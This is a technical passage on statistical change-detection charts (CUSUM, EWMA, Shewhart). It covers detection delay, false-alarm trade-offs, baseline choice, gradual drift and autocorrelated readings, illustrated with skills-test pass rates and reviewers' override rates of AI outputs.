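### Why delay grows with the logarithm of the false-alarm interval

Lorden's proof also shows why false alarms can be made rare without adding much delay. A CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new test at every reading and signalling as soon as one succeeds. Each test compares "the change began here" with "no change", and succeeds when its likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold A. If nothing has changed, the chance that a given test ever succeeds is at most 1/A. Lorden showed that the mean time to a false alarm for the whole series is then at least A readings. Setting A equal to γ therefore keeps false alarms as rare as required.

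After the change, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio has to climb to log γ (the natural logarithm). Its average gain per reading is the *information* in a reading, I, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When γ is large:

mean delay ≈ log γ / I

For a normal indicator, the log-likelihood ratio of a reading z is δ(z − δ/2). After the change, z averages δ, so the average log-likelihood ratio is I = δ²/2. A half-sigma shift gives 0.125 units of information per reading and a one-sigma shift gives 0.5, so halving the shift roughly quadruples the delay. Lorden also proved that no procedure can achieve a shorter worst-case delay than ln γ / I in the limit of large γ.

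The rule can be checked at practical settings against exact calculations by Moustakides and colleagues. For a half-sigma shift, a CUSUM with one false alarm per 100, 1,000 and 10,000 readings had mean delays of 14.4, 30.6 and 48.6 readings. The rule predicts that each tenfold increase in the interval between false alarms will add 2.303/0.125 = 18.4 readings to the delay. The actual increases were 16.2 and 18.0. The rule therefore gives a good estimate of the added delay, but its estimate of the total delay is much too high, at 55 readings in the middle case.

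Reducing false alarms delays detection far more on a Shewhart chart than on a CUSUM. Widening the Shewhart limits from 3 to 3.29 sigma lengthens the time between false alarms from 370 readings to about 1,000, but raises the mean delay in detecting a half-sigma shift from 155 readings to about 370. By the logarithmic rule, a CUSUM designed for that shift would take only about eight more readings to detect it for the same reduction in false alarms.

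For very small shifts, keeping false alarms rare adds a long delay to detection. With a shift of a tenth of a sigma and one false alarm per 100 readings, the CUSUM of Moustakides and colleagues took 56 readings to signal. Such a chart signals less than twice as often after the change as before it, so a single signal is weak evidence that anything has changed.

The rule also lets analysts compare very different kinds of data. Suppose reviewers normally override 10% of an AI system's outputs, and the rate falls to 5%. Each reviewed output then supplies an average of 0.05 × log(0.05/0.10) + 0.95 × log(0.95/0.90) = 0.0167 units of information. Even with one false alarm per million outputs, the rule gives a delay of about 830 outputs. If reviewers handle 1,000 outputs a day and their decisions are independent, the chart would signal within a day on average. The half-sigma fall on the skills test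 supplies more than seven times as much information per reading, but the test may be given only once a month or once a year.

### When the true shift differs from the target

The analyst must choose k before knowing the size of the decline, and a poor choice lengthens the detection delay. The next table gives mean delays, calculated with Siegmund's approximation, for three one-sided CUSUMs with different targets. Each has h set to give one false alarm per 240 readings on average.

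| True fall (sigma) | Target 0.5 (k = 0.25) | Target 1 (k = 0.5) | Target 2 (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50 | 62 | 87 |
| 0.5 | 20.6 | 23.4 | 36.0 |
| 1 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

A target that is wrong by a factor of two adds little delay. If the fall is half a sigma, a chart tuned to one sigma takes about three readings longer to detect it than a chart tuned to half a sigma, and a chart tuned to two sigma takes 15 readings longer. A target that is too small adds at most a reading or so when the fall is one or two sigma, because those delays are short anyway, but a target that is too large can add dozens of readings when the fall is small. This favours setting the target at the smallest decline that would justify action.

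When the fall is less than half the target, D stays negative even after it occurs, so the total still tends downwards and can reach the limit only by chance, as in a false alarm. The logarithmic rule no longer holds, and making false alarms rarer lengthens the delay proportionally much more. A chart tuned to two sigma could leave a lasting quarter-sigma decline undetected for many years, so the absence of an alarm would be poor evidence that skill was stable.

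Lorden's own remedy was to estimate the shift size from the data. The generalised likelihood ratio CUSUM finds the combination of starting time and shift size that best fits the readings, considering only shifts above some minimum. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that it achieves the logarithmic rule for every shift in its range, but it requires more computation. A simpler option is to run two or three ordinary CUSUMs with different values of k, each with a slightly higher h to limit their combined false alarms. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) describes another option, a single CUSUM designed for the hardest case in a range of possible distributions. This chart is expected to be somewhat slower than one designed for the true distributions.

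### From readings to calendar time

ARLs are measured in readings, but the people who use an indicator care about years. Suppose an education ministry uses a one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.25 to detect a lasting half-sigma fall in scores on the skills test, and will accept one false alarm every 20 years on average.

Twenty years of monthly data is 240 readings. Before any fall, D = −0.25, so b must satisfy [exp(b/2) − b/2 − 1]/0.125 = 240. This gives b = 7.08 and h = 5.92. After the fall, D = 0.25, and the mean delay is [exp(−3.54) + 3.54 − 1]/0.125 = 20.6 months, or 1.7 years. The table shows the same calculation for quarterly and annual data. The last column gives the delay of a one-sided Shewhart chart with the same number of false alarms.

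| Data | Readings in 20 years | h | CUSUM delay (readings) | CUSUM delay (years) | Shewhart delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 240 | 5.92 | 20.6 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Quarterly | 80 | 4.06 | 13.5 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Annual | 20 | 2.11 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 7.9 |

These delays are calculated rather than observed. For the same k and shift, Siegmund's formula gives delays within about 3% of those Moustakides and colleagues computed, at false-alarm intervals from 50 to 10,000 readings.

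The CUSUM shortens the detection delay by more than three years with monthly data, but by little more than one year with annual data. With annual data, keeping the delay tolerable requires a limit so low that the chart can accumulate only a few readings before it signals. An organisation with only annual data should not expect a better chart to make up for infrequent readings.

The table assumes that monthly and annual readings have the same sigma. On the skills test, chance alone would produce a sigma of 4 percentage points with 100 candidates per reading, so the monthly programme tests 1,200 people a year and the annual one 100. If the annual test also had 1,200 candidates, its sigma would be 1.15 points, and the fall of 2 points would be 1.73 sigma. A CUSUM tuned to that shift would again have a mean delay of about 1.7 years, although the approximation is rough for so few readings. Most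 of the gain from monthly testing therefore comes from testing more people. Spreading the same 1,200 candidates over twelve months would mainly help detect large, sudden falls, which could show up within weeks.

Allowing fewer false alarms lengthens the detection delay. With monthly data, the mean delay is 1.0 years with one false alarm every 5 years, 1.7 years with one every 20 years, and 2.7 years with one every 100 years. With annual data, one every 100 years would mean a delay of almost 15 years. Twenty charts, each with one false alarm in 20 years, would together produce about one false alarm a year.

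How many false alarms to accept depends on how much harm they do. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay use a model that includes the costs of sampling, searching for nonexistent causes and running a faulty process. The logarithmic rule gives a simpler estimate. Suppose a decline begins after T readings on average, a false alarm does harm W, and each reading during an undetected decline adds harm C. The expected harm is WT/γ from false alarms and about C(log γ)/I from delay. The total is smallest when γ = WTI/C. If a half-sigma decline comes once in 50 years, and a false alarm does as much harm as three months of undetected decline, then γ = 3 × 600 × 0.125 = 225 months, or about 19 years. The harms are hard to estimate for something like public trust, but the formula shows which estimates matter. If a false alarm would do twice as much harm, for instance by discrediting the programme, the interval between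 false alarms should be twice as long.

All these delays are means, and individual delays vary widely. For the monthly chart, the continuous approximation behind Siegmund's formula gives a standard deviation of about 13 months around the mean of 20.6. The chart would signal about a quarter of half-sigma falls within a year, but would take more than three years to signal about one in nine. False alarms are even less regular. A chart that averages one false alarm per 20 years still has roughly a one in five chance of producing one in the first five years. A ministry that promises to notice a decline "within two years" should therefore use the distribution of delays, not the mean. The free R package spc, which Knoth and colleagues use in their review, can calculate these distributions.

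### Changes that begin after monitoring starts

The ARLs in the first table are *zero-state* ARLs. They are calculated with the chart at its starting value when the change occurs, as it would be if the change came with the first reading. But an indicator may be stable for years before it declines, and by then the chart may have moved away from its starting value. The mean delay for a change at a later reading, given that no false alarm has come first, is the *conditional expected delay*. For later and later changes, this delay usually settles at a fixed value, the *steady-state* ARL. *The Steady-State Behavior of Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* (2018) describes a second version of the steady-state ARL, in which the analyst restarts the chart after each false alarm.

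For a CUSUM, the steady-state average run length is slightly shorter than the zero-state one, because the total may already be above zero when the change comes. For an EWMA with exact limits, the steady-state value is the longer of the two, because the limits have widened by the time of the change. *Comparison of EWMA, CUSUM and Shiryayev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting a Shift* (Srivastava and Wu, 1993) used a steady-state measure that allows for false alarms and restarts, and found the EWMA less efficient than the CUSUM and Shiryayev-Roberts procedures when false alarms are rare.

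The distinction matters for the compound designs that Knoth and colleagues reviewed, in which one chart's output feeds another. They found that nearly all the published comparisons favouring these designs were zero-state, and that many also compared the new chart with a poorly chosen alternative. One influential study, for example, compared a double EWMA (an EWMA of an EWMA) with a plain EWMA that had the same λ of 0.1. Both gave one false alarm per 200 readings. The double version took 57 readings to detect a shift of about 0.2 sigma, and the plain one took 69. But smoothing twice gives more weight to old data, as a smaller λ would. When Knoth and colleagues reduced the plain EWMA's λ to 0.05, it also took 57 readings.

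The plain and double EWMA charts both took just under 5 readings to detect a shift of about 1.1 sigma that was present from the start. When the shift came at the hundredth reading instead, the delay was 8.4 readings for the plain EWMA, 10.3 for the double and 12.6 for a triple EWMA. For a shift of about 2.2 sigma at the same point, the delays were 4.0, 6.3 and 8.5. After repeated smoothing, the chart continues to reflect the stable period after it has ended.

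The progressive mean chart is a more extreme example. It plots the average of every reading since monitoring began. It is excellent at detecting a change present from the start, because every reading carries evidence of it. After 100 stable readings, however, ten readings that are one sigma lower move the average by only about a tenth of a sigma. Knoth and colleagues report that the chart performs very poorly when the change comes late. A published "average since 2015" is a poor warning of recent decline for the same reason.

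Moustakides proved that, at the target shift, no chart with the same ARL to false alarm has a shorter worst-case delay than the CUSUM. The CUSUM's worst case is its zero-state delay, when the change comes at the first reading. A chart that beats the CUSUM in that case must therefore have a longer delay in some other situation. Knoth and colleagues observed this in a chart that feeds an EWMA into a CUSUM. That chart detected a half-sigma shift slightly faster than a well-chosen CUSUM if the change came within about the first five readings, but it had no advantage after that. It detected a 1.5-sigma shift more slowly than the CUSUM no matter when the change came.

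*An CUSUM Test with Observation-Adjusted Control Limits in Change Detection* (2023) proposes a CUSUM whose limit adjusts to the incoming readings, and reports that it performs much better than the standard chart when the change is present from the first reading. Its false alarms are also less regular. In the paper that supplied the EWMA figures above, Knoth and colleagues reject another elaborate design, the generally weighted moving average, which at least 66 papers had studied. A plain EWMA with a suitable λ did about as well or better for most shift sizes, whether the change came early or late. The more complex chart was slightly better only for late shifts larger than about two sigma.

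Zero-state figures are sometimes realistic. If a professional body starts testing its members because they have just adopted an AI tool, a fall in skill may well begin with the first reading. An EWMA with exact limits, or a CUSUM that starts partway to its limit, then has a real advantage. But the body needs a baseline from before its members adopted the tool, since readings taken after the decline began would set the normal level too low.

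## Gradual drift and the choice of baseline

The run lengths in the previous section are for a *step shift*, a sudden lasting change in the mean. A *drift* is a change that grows with each period. Skill that fades as people practise less, or checking that becomes slightly less thorough each month, would probably produce a drift. Bissell (1984), in *The Performance of Control Charts and Cusums Under Linear Trend*, noted that statisticians had documented run lengths well for steps, although a real signal may come from gradual change.

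A drift is a shift that changes in size over time. At first it is too small for any chart to detect, but if it continues, every chart will eventually detect it, as long as the baseline stays at its level from before the decline. The choice of baseline therefore matters at least as much as the choice of chart.

### How long a drift takes to trigger a signal

Suppose the mean falls by s sigma per period. Ignoring noise for the moment, the reading in period t is exactly st sigma below the baseline. The CUSUM stays at zero until st exceeds the allowance k, which takes k/s periods. After that, successive readings add s, 2s, 3s and so on, so after u more periods the total is about su²/2. It reaches h when u = √(2h/s), which gives:

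time to signal ≈ k/s + √(2h/s)

With s = 0.05, k = 0.5 and h = 5, the chart signals after 10 + 14.1, or about 24, periods, when the mean has moved 1.2 sigma. On the skills test, this drift lowers the pass rate by 0.2 percentage points a month, so the signal comes after two years, when the underlying rate has fallen from 80% to about 75%.

Multiplying the formula by s gives the size of the fall at the signal, k + √(2hs). A slower drift therefore takes longer to trigger a signal, but the fall is smaller when the signal comes. At 0.01 sigma a month, the formula gives a delay of 82 months and a fall of 0.8 sigma.

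Noise usually makes the chart signal earlier. While the mean is still within the allowance, chance bad readings lift the total above zero, but good readings cannot take it below zero. The total is therefore often already above zero when the mean passes the allowance. The table compares the formula with mean delays that Zou, Liu and Wang published in 2009 for a one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5.62. The published delays come from the manual of the R package spc, which reproduces results from several studies of drift.

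| Drift per reading (sigma) | Formula (readings) | Published mean delay (readings) | Fall by the mean delay (sigma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 606 | 275 | 0.28 |
| 0.005 | 147 | 98.6 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 84 | 61.8 | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 25.0 | 21.6 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 | 15.6 | 14.7 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The formula predicts the detection delay well for fast drifts but greatly overestimates it for slow ones. Some of the early signals at the slowest drift occur by chance. This chart gives a false alarm about once in 1,730 readings, so even a stable indicator would have a 15% chance of producing one within 275 readings.

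The choice of allowance, k, affects detection delay less for a drift than for a step. Zou, Liu and Wang also tried k = 0.25 and k = 0.75, adjusting h to keep false alarms equally rare. The three charts took between 21.6 and 22.7 readings to detect a drift of 0.05 sigma. At 0.01 sigma, the delay was 56.9 readings with k = 0.25 and 69.3 with k = 0.75.

A drift also makes the CUSUM's estimate of when the change began too late. The estimate is the last time the CUSUM was at zero, which is roughly when the mean passed the allowance. In the noise-free example, that is ten months after the decline started. The CUSUM underestimates the size of the fall too, because it averages the fall since the last zero. This average is about 0.9 sigma, while the current fall is 1.2 sigma. If the organisation needs another year to respond, the fall will be 1.8 sigma by then.

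### How much faster than a Shewhart chart?

Aerne, Champ and Rigdon (1991), in *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend*, compared Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts when the mean changes at a constant rate. The next table shows some of their results for CUSUM and EWMA, again from the spc manual. Both charts are two-sided and give one false alarm per 465 readings on average. The EWMA has λ = 0.133.

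| Drift per reading (sigma) | Shewhart delay (readings) | EWMA delay (readings) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0056 | 137 | 77 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 96 | 54 | 1.8 |
| 0.032 | 44 | 26 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 19.1 | 13.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.32 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.75 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

The EWMA detects even a slow drift less than twice as fast as the Shewhart chart, whereas charts with memory detect a one-sigma step four or five times as fast. The advantage is smaller for a drift because the Shewhart chart is slow only while the shift is small, and a drift keeps growing. The earlier signal can still be useful. With monthly data and a drift of 0.01 sigma a month, the EWMA signals three and a half years earlier, after a fall of about half a sigma instead of one sigma.

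Adding run rules to a Shewhart chart reduces the difference. At the same drift, the chart took 73 readings to signal with an added rule for four of five readings beyond a closer limit, and 75 with an added rule for ten readings in a row on the same side of the center line.

The advantage disappears when the drift reaches about three-quarters of a sigma per reading. Few societal indicators would fall that fast from month to month, but annual readings bring the drift closer to that rate. Suppose the testing body pools its 1,200 candidates a year into one result. A drift of 0.01 sigma per month becomes 0.42 sigma per reading, because a year's decline accumulates between readings and the pooled result has a smaller sigma. At that rate the Shewhart chart took 6.4 readings and the EWMA 5.7. The EWMA's lead is then less than nine months. (False alarms would also be much rarer than with monthly data,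 since 465 readings would take 465 years.)

F. F. Gan's 1991 results for EWMA charts, which the manual also reproduces, show that the best λ depends on the speed of the drift. All three charts gave one false alarm per 500 readings. For a drift of 0.01 sigma per reading, the mean delay was 82 readings with λ = 0.676, 61 with λ = 0.242 and 53 with λ = 0.047. For a drift of 0.1 sigma per reading, λ = 0.242 was best, with a mean delay of 14.2 readings, but λ = 0.047 was only about one reading slower.

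Some charts detect a step change well only if it is present from the first reading. This is much less of a problem for a plain EWMA when the change is a gradual drift. In simulations in the spc manual, a chart with λ = 0.1 took 13.0 readings to detect a drift of 0.1 sigma that began at the first reading, and 12.8 when the drift began at the fifty-first.

A chart designed for drift can do somewhat better. Zou, Liu and Wang tested a generalised likelihood ratio chart that assumes a linear trend instead of a step, and it had the best overall performance when false alarms were very rare. The two standard charts performed about equally well. At a drift of 0.01 sigma, the best of their three EWMAs took 55.6 readings to signal and the best of their three CUSUMs took 56.9.

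### How a moving baseline absorbs a decline

All these results assume that the baseline stays fixed, but analysts often update it because populations and tests change and an old baseline looks out of date. Suppose the baseline is itself an EWMA, which moves a fraction w of the way towards each new reading.

If the mean falls by s per period, the gap between a new reading and the baseline first widens. Each period the decline adds s to the gap, and the update then removes a fraction w of it. The gap stops growing when the two are equal:

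w × gap = s, so gap = s/w

With s = 0.05 and w = 0.1, the steady gap is 0.5 sigma. This equals the allowance of a CUSUM with k = 0.5, so the total does not tend to rise, however far the indicator has fallen. The next table shows the skills test over ten years of this drift, without noise.

| Month | True pass rate (%) | Fall from fixed baseline (sigma) | Fall from moving baseline (sigma) |
|---|---|---|---|
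| 12 | 77.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 24 | 75.2 | 1.2 | 0.46 |
| 60 | 68.0 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| 120 | 56.0 | 6.0 | 0.50 |

A CUSUM signals in month 24 with the fixed baseline, but its total never leaves zero with the moving baseline. Real readings are noisy, so the moving-baseline chart would still signal sometimes, and more often than it would for a stable indicator. But it would signal no more often after a fall of 24 points than after a fall of five, and an investigator comparing recent results with the current baseline would find a difference of only half a sigma.

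This kind of baseline hides any steady drift slower than k × w per reading. Other moving baselines have the same defect. The average of the previous twelve readings lags a drift by 6.5 periods, which is 0.33 sigma in the example and too little to raise the total. An average of the previous sixty lags by 30.5 periods, or 1.5 sigma, which is enough for the chart to signal. The worst case is the common comparison with last year's figure, where each reading becomes the baseline for the next. An annual CUSUM with k = 0.5 therefore has no tendency to signal a loss of half a sigma every year.

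Some charts use a moving baseline deliberately. Louw, Malela-Majika and colleagues (2026), in *Windowed Mean Drift Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, describe one that places its limits around the latest EWMA and uses the weight that gives the smallest forecast errors. They designed it for readings that depend on earlier ones, such as the temperature of a computer processor, which rises and falls with the workload. Following those movements prevents many pointless alarms. However, the gap formula implies that the chart is less sensitive to a slow, steady decline, although Louw and colleagues describe it as more sensitive to gradual drift. With w = 0.1 and limits at three standard deviations of the forecast error, the mean could fall by almost 0.3 of that standard deviation per reading without the gap ever reaching a limit.

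Their improved version ignores further signals for a set number of readings after each alarm, while the process settles at a new level. This is sensible if the new level is harmless, but for an indicator of human skill it would mean accepting each loss as normal without anyone deciding to.

Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does (2019), in *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance*, tested a gentler method, in which every sample that gives no signal joins the baseline with equal weight. They simulated 100,000 charts for each scenario. When the process was stable, updating made the charts perform much more similarly, because the estimates kept improving.

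The results were worse when half-sigma shifts occurred and the analyst could not tell real signals from false ones, because undetected shifts contaminated the baseline. CUSUMs that started from five samples gave false alarms on 0.54% of stable samples, compared with 0.26% when the analyst could identify real shifts and remove the affected samples. The EWMA's rates were 0.91% and 0.24%. Starting from 200 samples nearly eliminated the difference. But each simulated shift ended once the chart signalled, so contamination could not build up for years, as it could during a drift whose cause nobody finds.

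### The risks of a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline does not shift along with a decline, but any error in it is permanent. The simplest source of error is estimating the baseline from too few readings. If the baseline mean is slightly too high, normal readings look like a small decline, and the CUSUM adds up the difference. A mean that is too low hides part of a real decline.

The table below uses Siegmund's approximation to show how a one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 performs when the baseline mean, estimated from n readings, is wrong by one standard error (sigma/√n). With an exact baseline, this chart gives a false alarm every 938 readings on average and detects a one-sigma fall after an average of 10.3 readings.

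| Baseline readings | Error (sigma) | False-alarm interval: too high / too low | Delay for a one-sigma fall: too high / too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 199 / 5,715 | 7.8 / 15.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 415 / 2,259 | 8.9 / 12.3 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 619 / 1,446 | 9.6 / 11.2 |

About one baseline in three has an error larger than these. Even 400 readings, or 33 years of monthly data, leave the false-alarm interval uncertain by a factor of more than two. Two ministries could follow the same procedure with the same kind of data and get very different numbers of false alarms, just because their baselines differed by chance. *On the design of control charts with guaranteed conditional performance* (2020) notes that this happens even when the analyst knows the shape of the distribution.

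Errors in the estimate of sigma also affect false alarms. In *A head-to-head comparative study of the conditional performance of control charts*, Zwetsloot and Woodall (2017) simulated 50,000 baselines for charts with an intended false-alarm interval of 200 readings. The Shewhart chart's performance depended almost entirely on the estimate of sigma. With baselines of 50 single readings, the standard deviation of its false-alarm interval was 1,362 readings. The interval varied less for the CUSUM and least for the EWMA, but errors in the baseline mean raised the false-alarm rate of both, because charts that can detect small shifts in the mean also react to small errors in its estimate.

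One remedy is to widen the limits. In *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011), Gandy and Kvaløy treat the interval between false alarms as a random quantity, because it depends on the baseline sample. *CUSUM Charts with Controlled Conditional Performance Under Estimated Parameters* (2016) sets the limits so that this interval exceeds a chosen minimum with a chosen probability. The method repeatedly resamples the baseline data to see how much the estimates could vary.

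Protecting against an error in the baseline delays detection. Suppose a baseline has 25 readings, and the analyst wants at least 938 readings between false alarms even if the baseline mean is one standard error too high. By Siegmund's approximation, the alarm threshold h must rise from 5 to about 7.4. If the baseline is in fact correct, the higher threshold increases the delay in detecting a one-sigma fall from 10.3 readings to 15.2.

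Adjusting the limits to get the right *average* false-alarm interval over all possible baselines is simpler but can mislead. Knoth (2021), in *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior*, gives an example with charts that monitor the standard deviation. With limits set this way, a chart with a baseline of ten samples appeared to detect a 20% increase in 13.1 readings on average, while a chart with a perfectly known baseline needed 22.6. This apparent advantage arose because a few baselines led to extremely long waits for a false alarm, which raised the average and allowed tighter limits. The tighter limits also made early false alarms more likely. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) also warns that early false alarms can become more common even as the average run length increases.

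Knoth prefers to control the probability of a false alarm within the period for which the organisation plans to use the chart. A public body could explain this probability more easily than an average over hypothetical baselines. For example, it could tell a minister that there is a one in four chance of a false alarm in the next ten years.

A baseline can also come from an atypical period. An unusually easy set of exams would set the baseline mean too high and cause a series of false alarms. More data from the same period would not correct this error, because it would have the same bias.

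A decline that has already begun is harder to notice. Suppose the mean fell by 0.05 sigma a month throughout a 25-month baseline, a total of 1.2 sigma. The baseline mean would match the level halfway through that period, so the chart would miss about half of the loss. A standard test for a linear trend, at the 5% level, would fail to find the drift more than half the time. If the decline continued after the baseline period, the chart would still signal, because the baseline would by then be fixed. But if the decline had ended before the baseline period began, the baseline would be set at the lower level and the chart would not show the loss.

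### Charts that start without a baseline

*A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) gives 100 to 125 observations as the usual guideline for setting up a chart, close to Shewhart's minimum of 100. A self-starting chart, which Douglas Hawkins proposed in 1987, avoids this long wait. It begins after a few readings and compares each new one with the mean and standard deviation of all earlier ones. If a reading gives no signal, the chart then uses it to update both estimates.

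When nothing has changed, a self-starting CUSUM can have exactly the same average run length (ARL) as a chart with a known baseline. *CUSUM Average Run Length* (2019) discusses a dispute about how useful this guarantee is. The ARL is an average over all possible first readings, and critics object that a user with unusual early readings may get quite different results. Zwetsloot and colleagues add that these charts rely on strict assumptions about the data, which can be impossible to verify.

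Missing early changes is a more serious weakness for monitoring decline. *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (2021) calls the stable period before a shift the chart's "learning time". Ignoring noise, suppose an indicator is stable for ten readings, then falls by one sigma and stays there. The running mean starts to follow it down, and by the eleventh lower reading the gap has shrunk to half a sigma. With k = 0.5, the CUSUM's total peaks at about 2.2 and then declines. If h is 5, only random variation could produce a signal. The total would reach 5 without it only if the fall came after about 25 stable readings.

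If a drift is present from the first reading, the running mean falls half as fast as the indicator, so the chart reacts as if the drift were half as steep. With s = 0.05, the noise-free delay rises from 24 readings to 40, by which time the indicator has fallen two sigma. The real delay would probably be longer, because the trend also inflates the chart's estimate of sigma.

An organisation that starts measuring skill after its staff have adopted an AI tool is in this position. A self-starting chart could still detect a sudden further loss, and using one is better than going years without monitoring. Zwetsloot and colleagues repeat a recommendation to re-examine the whole series once enough data exist, as in an ordinary Phase I study. That review could find an early decline that the chart had absorbed into its baseline, if the organisation had kept the original readings.

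### Fixing, checking and resetting the baseline

The best default for detecting slow decline is a frozen reference period. The organisation chooses the dates before looking at later results, preferably before the suspected cause could have had an effect, and does not update the baseline automatically. If it can collect only two or three years of baseline data, it can test more people each month to reduce the baseline error in percentage points.

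A frozen baseline eventually goes out of date. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend checking regularly whether it still fits, using recent data that produced no signal, and suggest that more frequent false alarms could trigger the check. This advice is reasonable for a factory but risky for a declining skill, because data collected during a slow drift can go years without producing a signal, and the first real signals may look like false alarms. Analysts should therefore compare recent readings with the original baseline and investigate why they differ, since a poor fit alone does not justify a new baseline.

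An external standard removes the need to estimate a normal level. For example, a professional body might decide that at least 75% of candidates must pass, and measure deviations from that figure. The standard stays fixed as performance declines, and an unrepresentative starting period cannot bias it, although the analyst still has to estimate sigma. However, a chart based on an external standard shows whether performance is acceptable, not whether it has changed. If the pass rate starts at 80% and loses 0.2 points a month, it takes 25 months to fall to the standard. An external standard therefore suits decisions about safety, while a frozen baseline gives earlier warning of a decline.

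Two charts, one using the frozen baseline and the other a smoothed baseline with w = 0.1, can distinguish sudden changes from slow ones. A signal from both suggests a recent, fairly abrupt fall. If only the frozen chart signals, the likely cause is a slow drift or an error in its baseline. When no trustworthy reference period exists, a very slow moving baseline can substitute. With w = 0.01, the noise-free CUSUM takes 26 readings to detect a drift of 0.05 sigma per reading, only two more than with a fixed baseline. This baseline would still hide drifts slower than 0.005 sigma per reading, and its starting value needs the same care as any other baseline.

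The rules for resetting a chart matter as much as its statistics. Restarting the CUSUM's total at zero after an investigation is routine and leaves the baseline unchanged. Moving the baseline means declaring a new level normal, and an organisation under pressure to stop an alarm has a motive to do that. Simulations by Huberts and colleagues support a strict rule for moving it, since updating worked well when the analyst could identify the cause of a signal and remove the affected data. Each move should have a written reason that names the cause, cites evidence other than the indicator itself, and states whether the change in level is acceptable. "The test now covers new material" could qualify if trial results on both versions support it, but "Scores have been lower for three years" could not, because it names no cause and cites only the indicator.

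The organisation should also keep the old baseline and publish the total change since the first baseline. If it reset the skills test's baseline three times, each time after a fall of 1.2 sigma, each report would show a loss of about five points, but the pass rate would have fallen from 80% to below 66%.

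## Correlated readings, survey error and changes of method

The run lengths in the earlier sections assume that each reading is independent of the ones before it, which is rarely true of societal indicators. A scandal that lowers trust in March will usually still be lowering it in April. This tendency of readings close in time to resemble each other is called *autocorrelation*. Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*, trace it to how often the analyst takes readings. If the effect of a disturbance has not worn off by the next reading, it affects both readings. Monthly data are therefore more prone to autocorrelation than annual data.

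The simplest model of such a series is the first-order autoregressive model:

Xₜ − μ = φ(Xₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ

Here μ is the mean, φ is a coefficient between −1 and 1, and εₜ is a new, independent shock. With φ = 0.5, half of this month's deviation from the mean carries over to next month and a quarter to the month after. The series spends long stretches on one side of the mean, even though the mean, which the control chart is meant to monitor, stays fixed.

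### How correlation produces false alarms

A CUSUM adds up readings, so its false alarms depend on how much sums vary. In *Control Charts for Monitoring the Mean of AR(1) Data*, Wieringa (1998) gives the covariances for this model, which imply that readings k periods apart have a correlation of φᵏ. Each pair of readings adds its covariance twice to the variance of the sum. For a long run of n readings:

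Var(sum) ≈ nσ² × (1 + 2φ + 2φ² + …) = nσ² × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

With φ = 0.5 the last factor is 3, so sums have three times the variance they would have if the readings were independent. Three such readings contain about as much information about the mean as one independent reading. With φ = 0.9 the factor is 19.

An analyst who ignores positive correlation between readings will get many more false alarms. A one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 gives a false alarm on average once every 938 readings if the readings are independent. If their autocorrelation is φ = 0.5, it gives one every 40 to 50 readings, a rough estimate obtained by dividing k and h by √3 before using Siegmund's approximation. With monthly data, that is about one false alarm every four years instead of one every 78.

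Yes-or-no data have the same problem. In *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, Mousavi and Reynolds calculated how often a CUSUM chart and a Shewhart chart give false alarms when 1% of items are defective and defects tend to follow one another. The CUSUM chart is tuned to detect a rise to 2.5%, and the Shewhart chart counts defects in batches of 100.

| Correlation between successive items | Chance of a defect just after a defect | Items per false alarm, CUSUM | Items per false alarm, Shewhart |
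|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 29,249 | 29,135 |
| 0.05 | 6% | 18,465 | 16,957 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 12,661 | 11,200 |
| 0.2 | 21% | 6,988 | 6,000 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 2,271 | 1,925 |

A correlation of 0.1 is hard to notice in a plot, but it more than doubles the rate of false alarms. Decisions by people who review an AI system's outputs could easily be this correlated, because similar cases arrive together and a reviewer who has just found an error may check the next output more carefully. An earlier section's estimate that a chart could detect a halved override rate within a day depended on the decisions being independent.

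To account for correlation, Mousavi and Reynolds propose a CUSUM whose weights depend on the previous outcome. With a correlation of 0.5, a defect after a good item adds log(0.0125/0.005) = 0.92 to the total. A defect right after another adds only log(0.5125/0.505) = 0.015, because a second defect is likely whether or not the defect rate has risen.

A Shewhart chart for single measurements is a partial exception. Wieringa notes that if its limits lie three overall standard deviations from the mean, positive autocorrelation makes the average wait for a false alarm slightly longer. The same share of readings falls outside the limits, but those readings come in clusters. False alarms become more common if the analyst estimates sigma from differences between successive readings. For a series with φ = 0.5, that estimate is only 71% of the true sigma, so limits meant to lie at three sigma lie at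 2.1, and 3.4% of readings fall outside them.

Shewhart's estimate of sigma from short-run scatter worked for his insulating material because engineers then found and removed the causes of the instability. If an indicator normally wanders slowly and nobody can remove the causes, the same method keeps producing alarms. Both cases leave the same pattern in the data, so someone has to judge whether the swings have causes worth finding.

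### Wider limits or forecast errors

Analysts have two main ways to adjust a chart for correlated data. They can keep charting the readings but widen the control limits, or fit a forecasting model and chart its errors.

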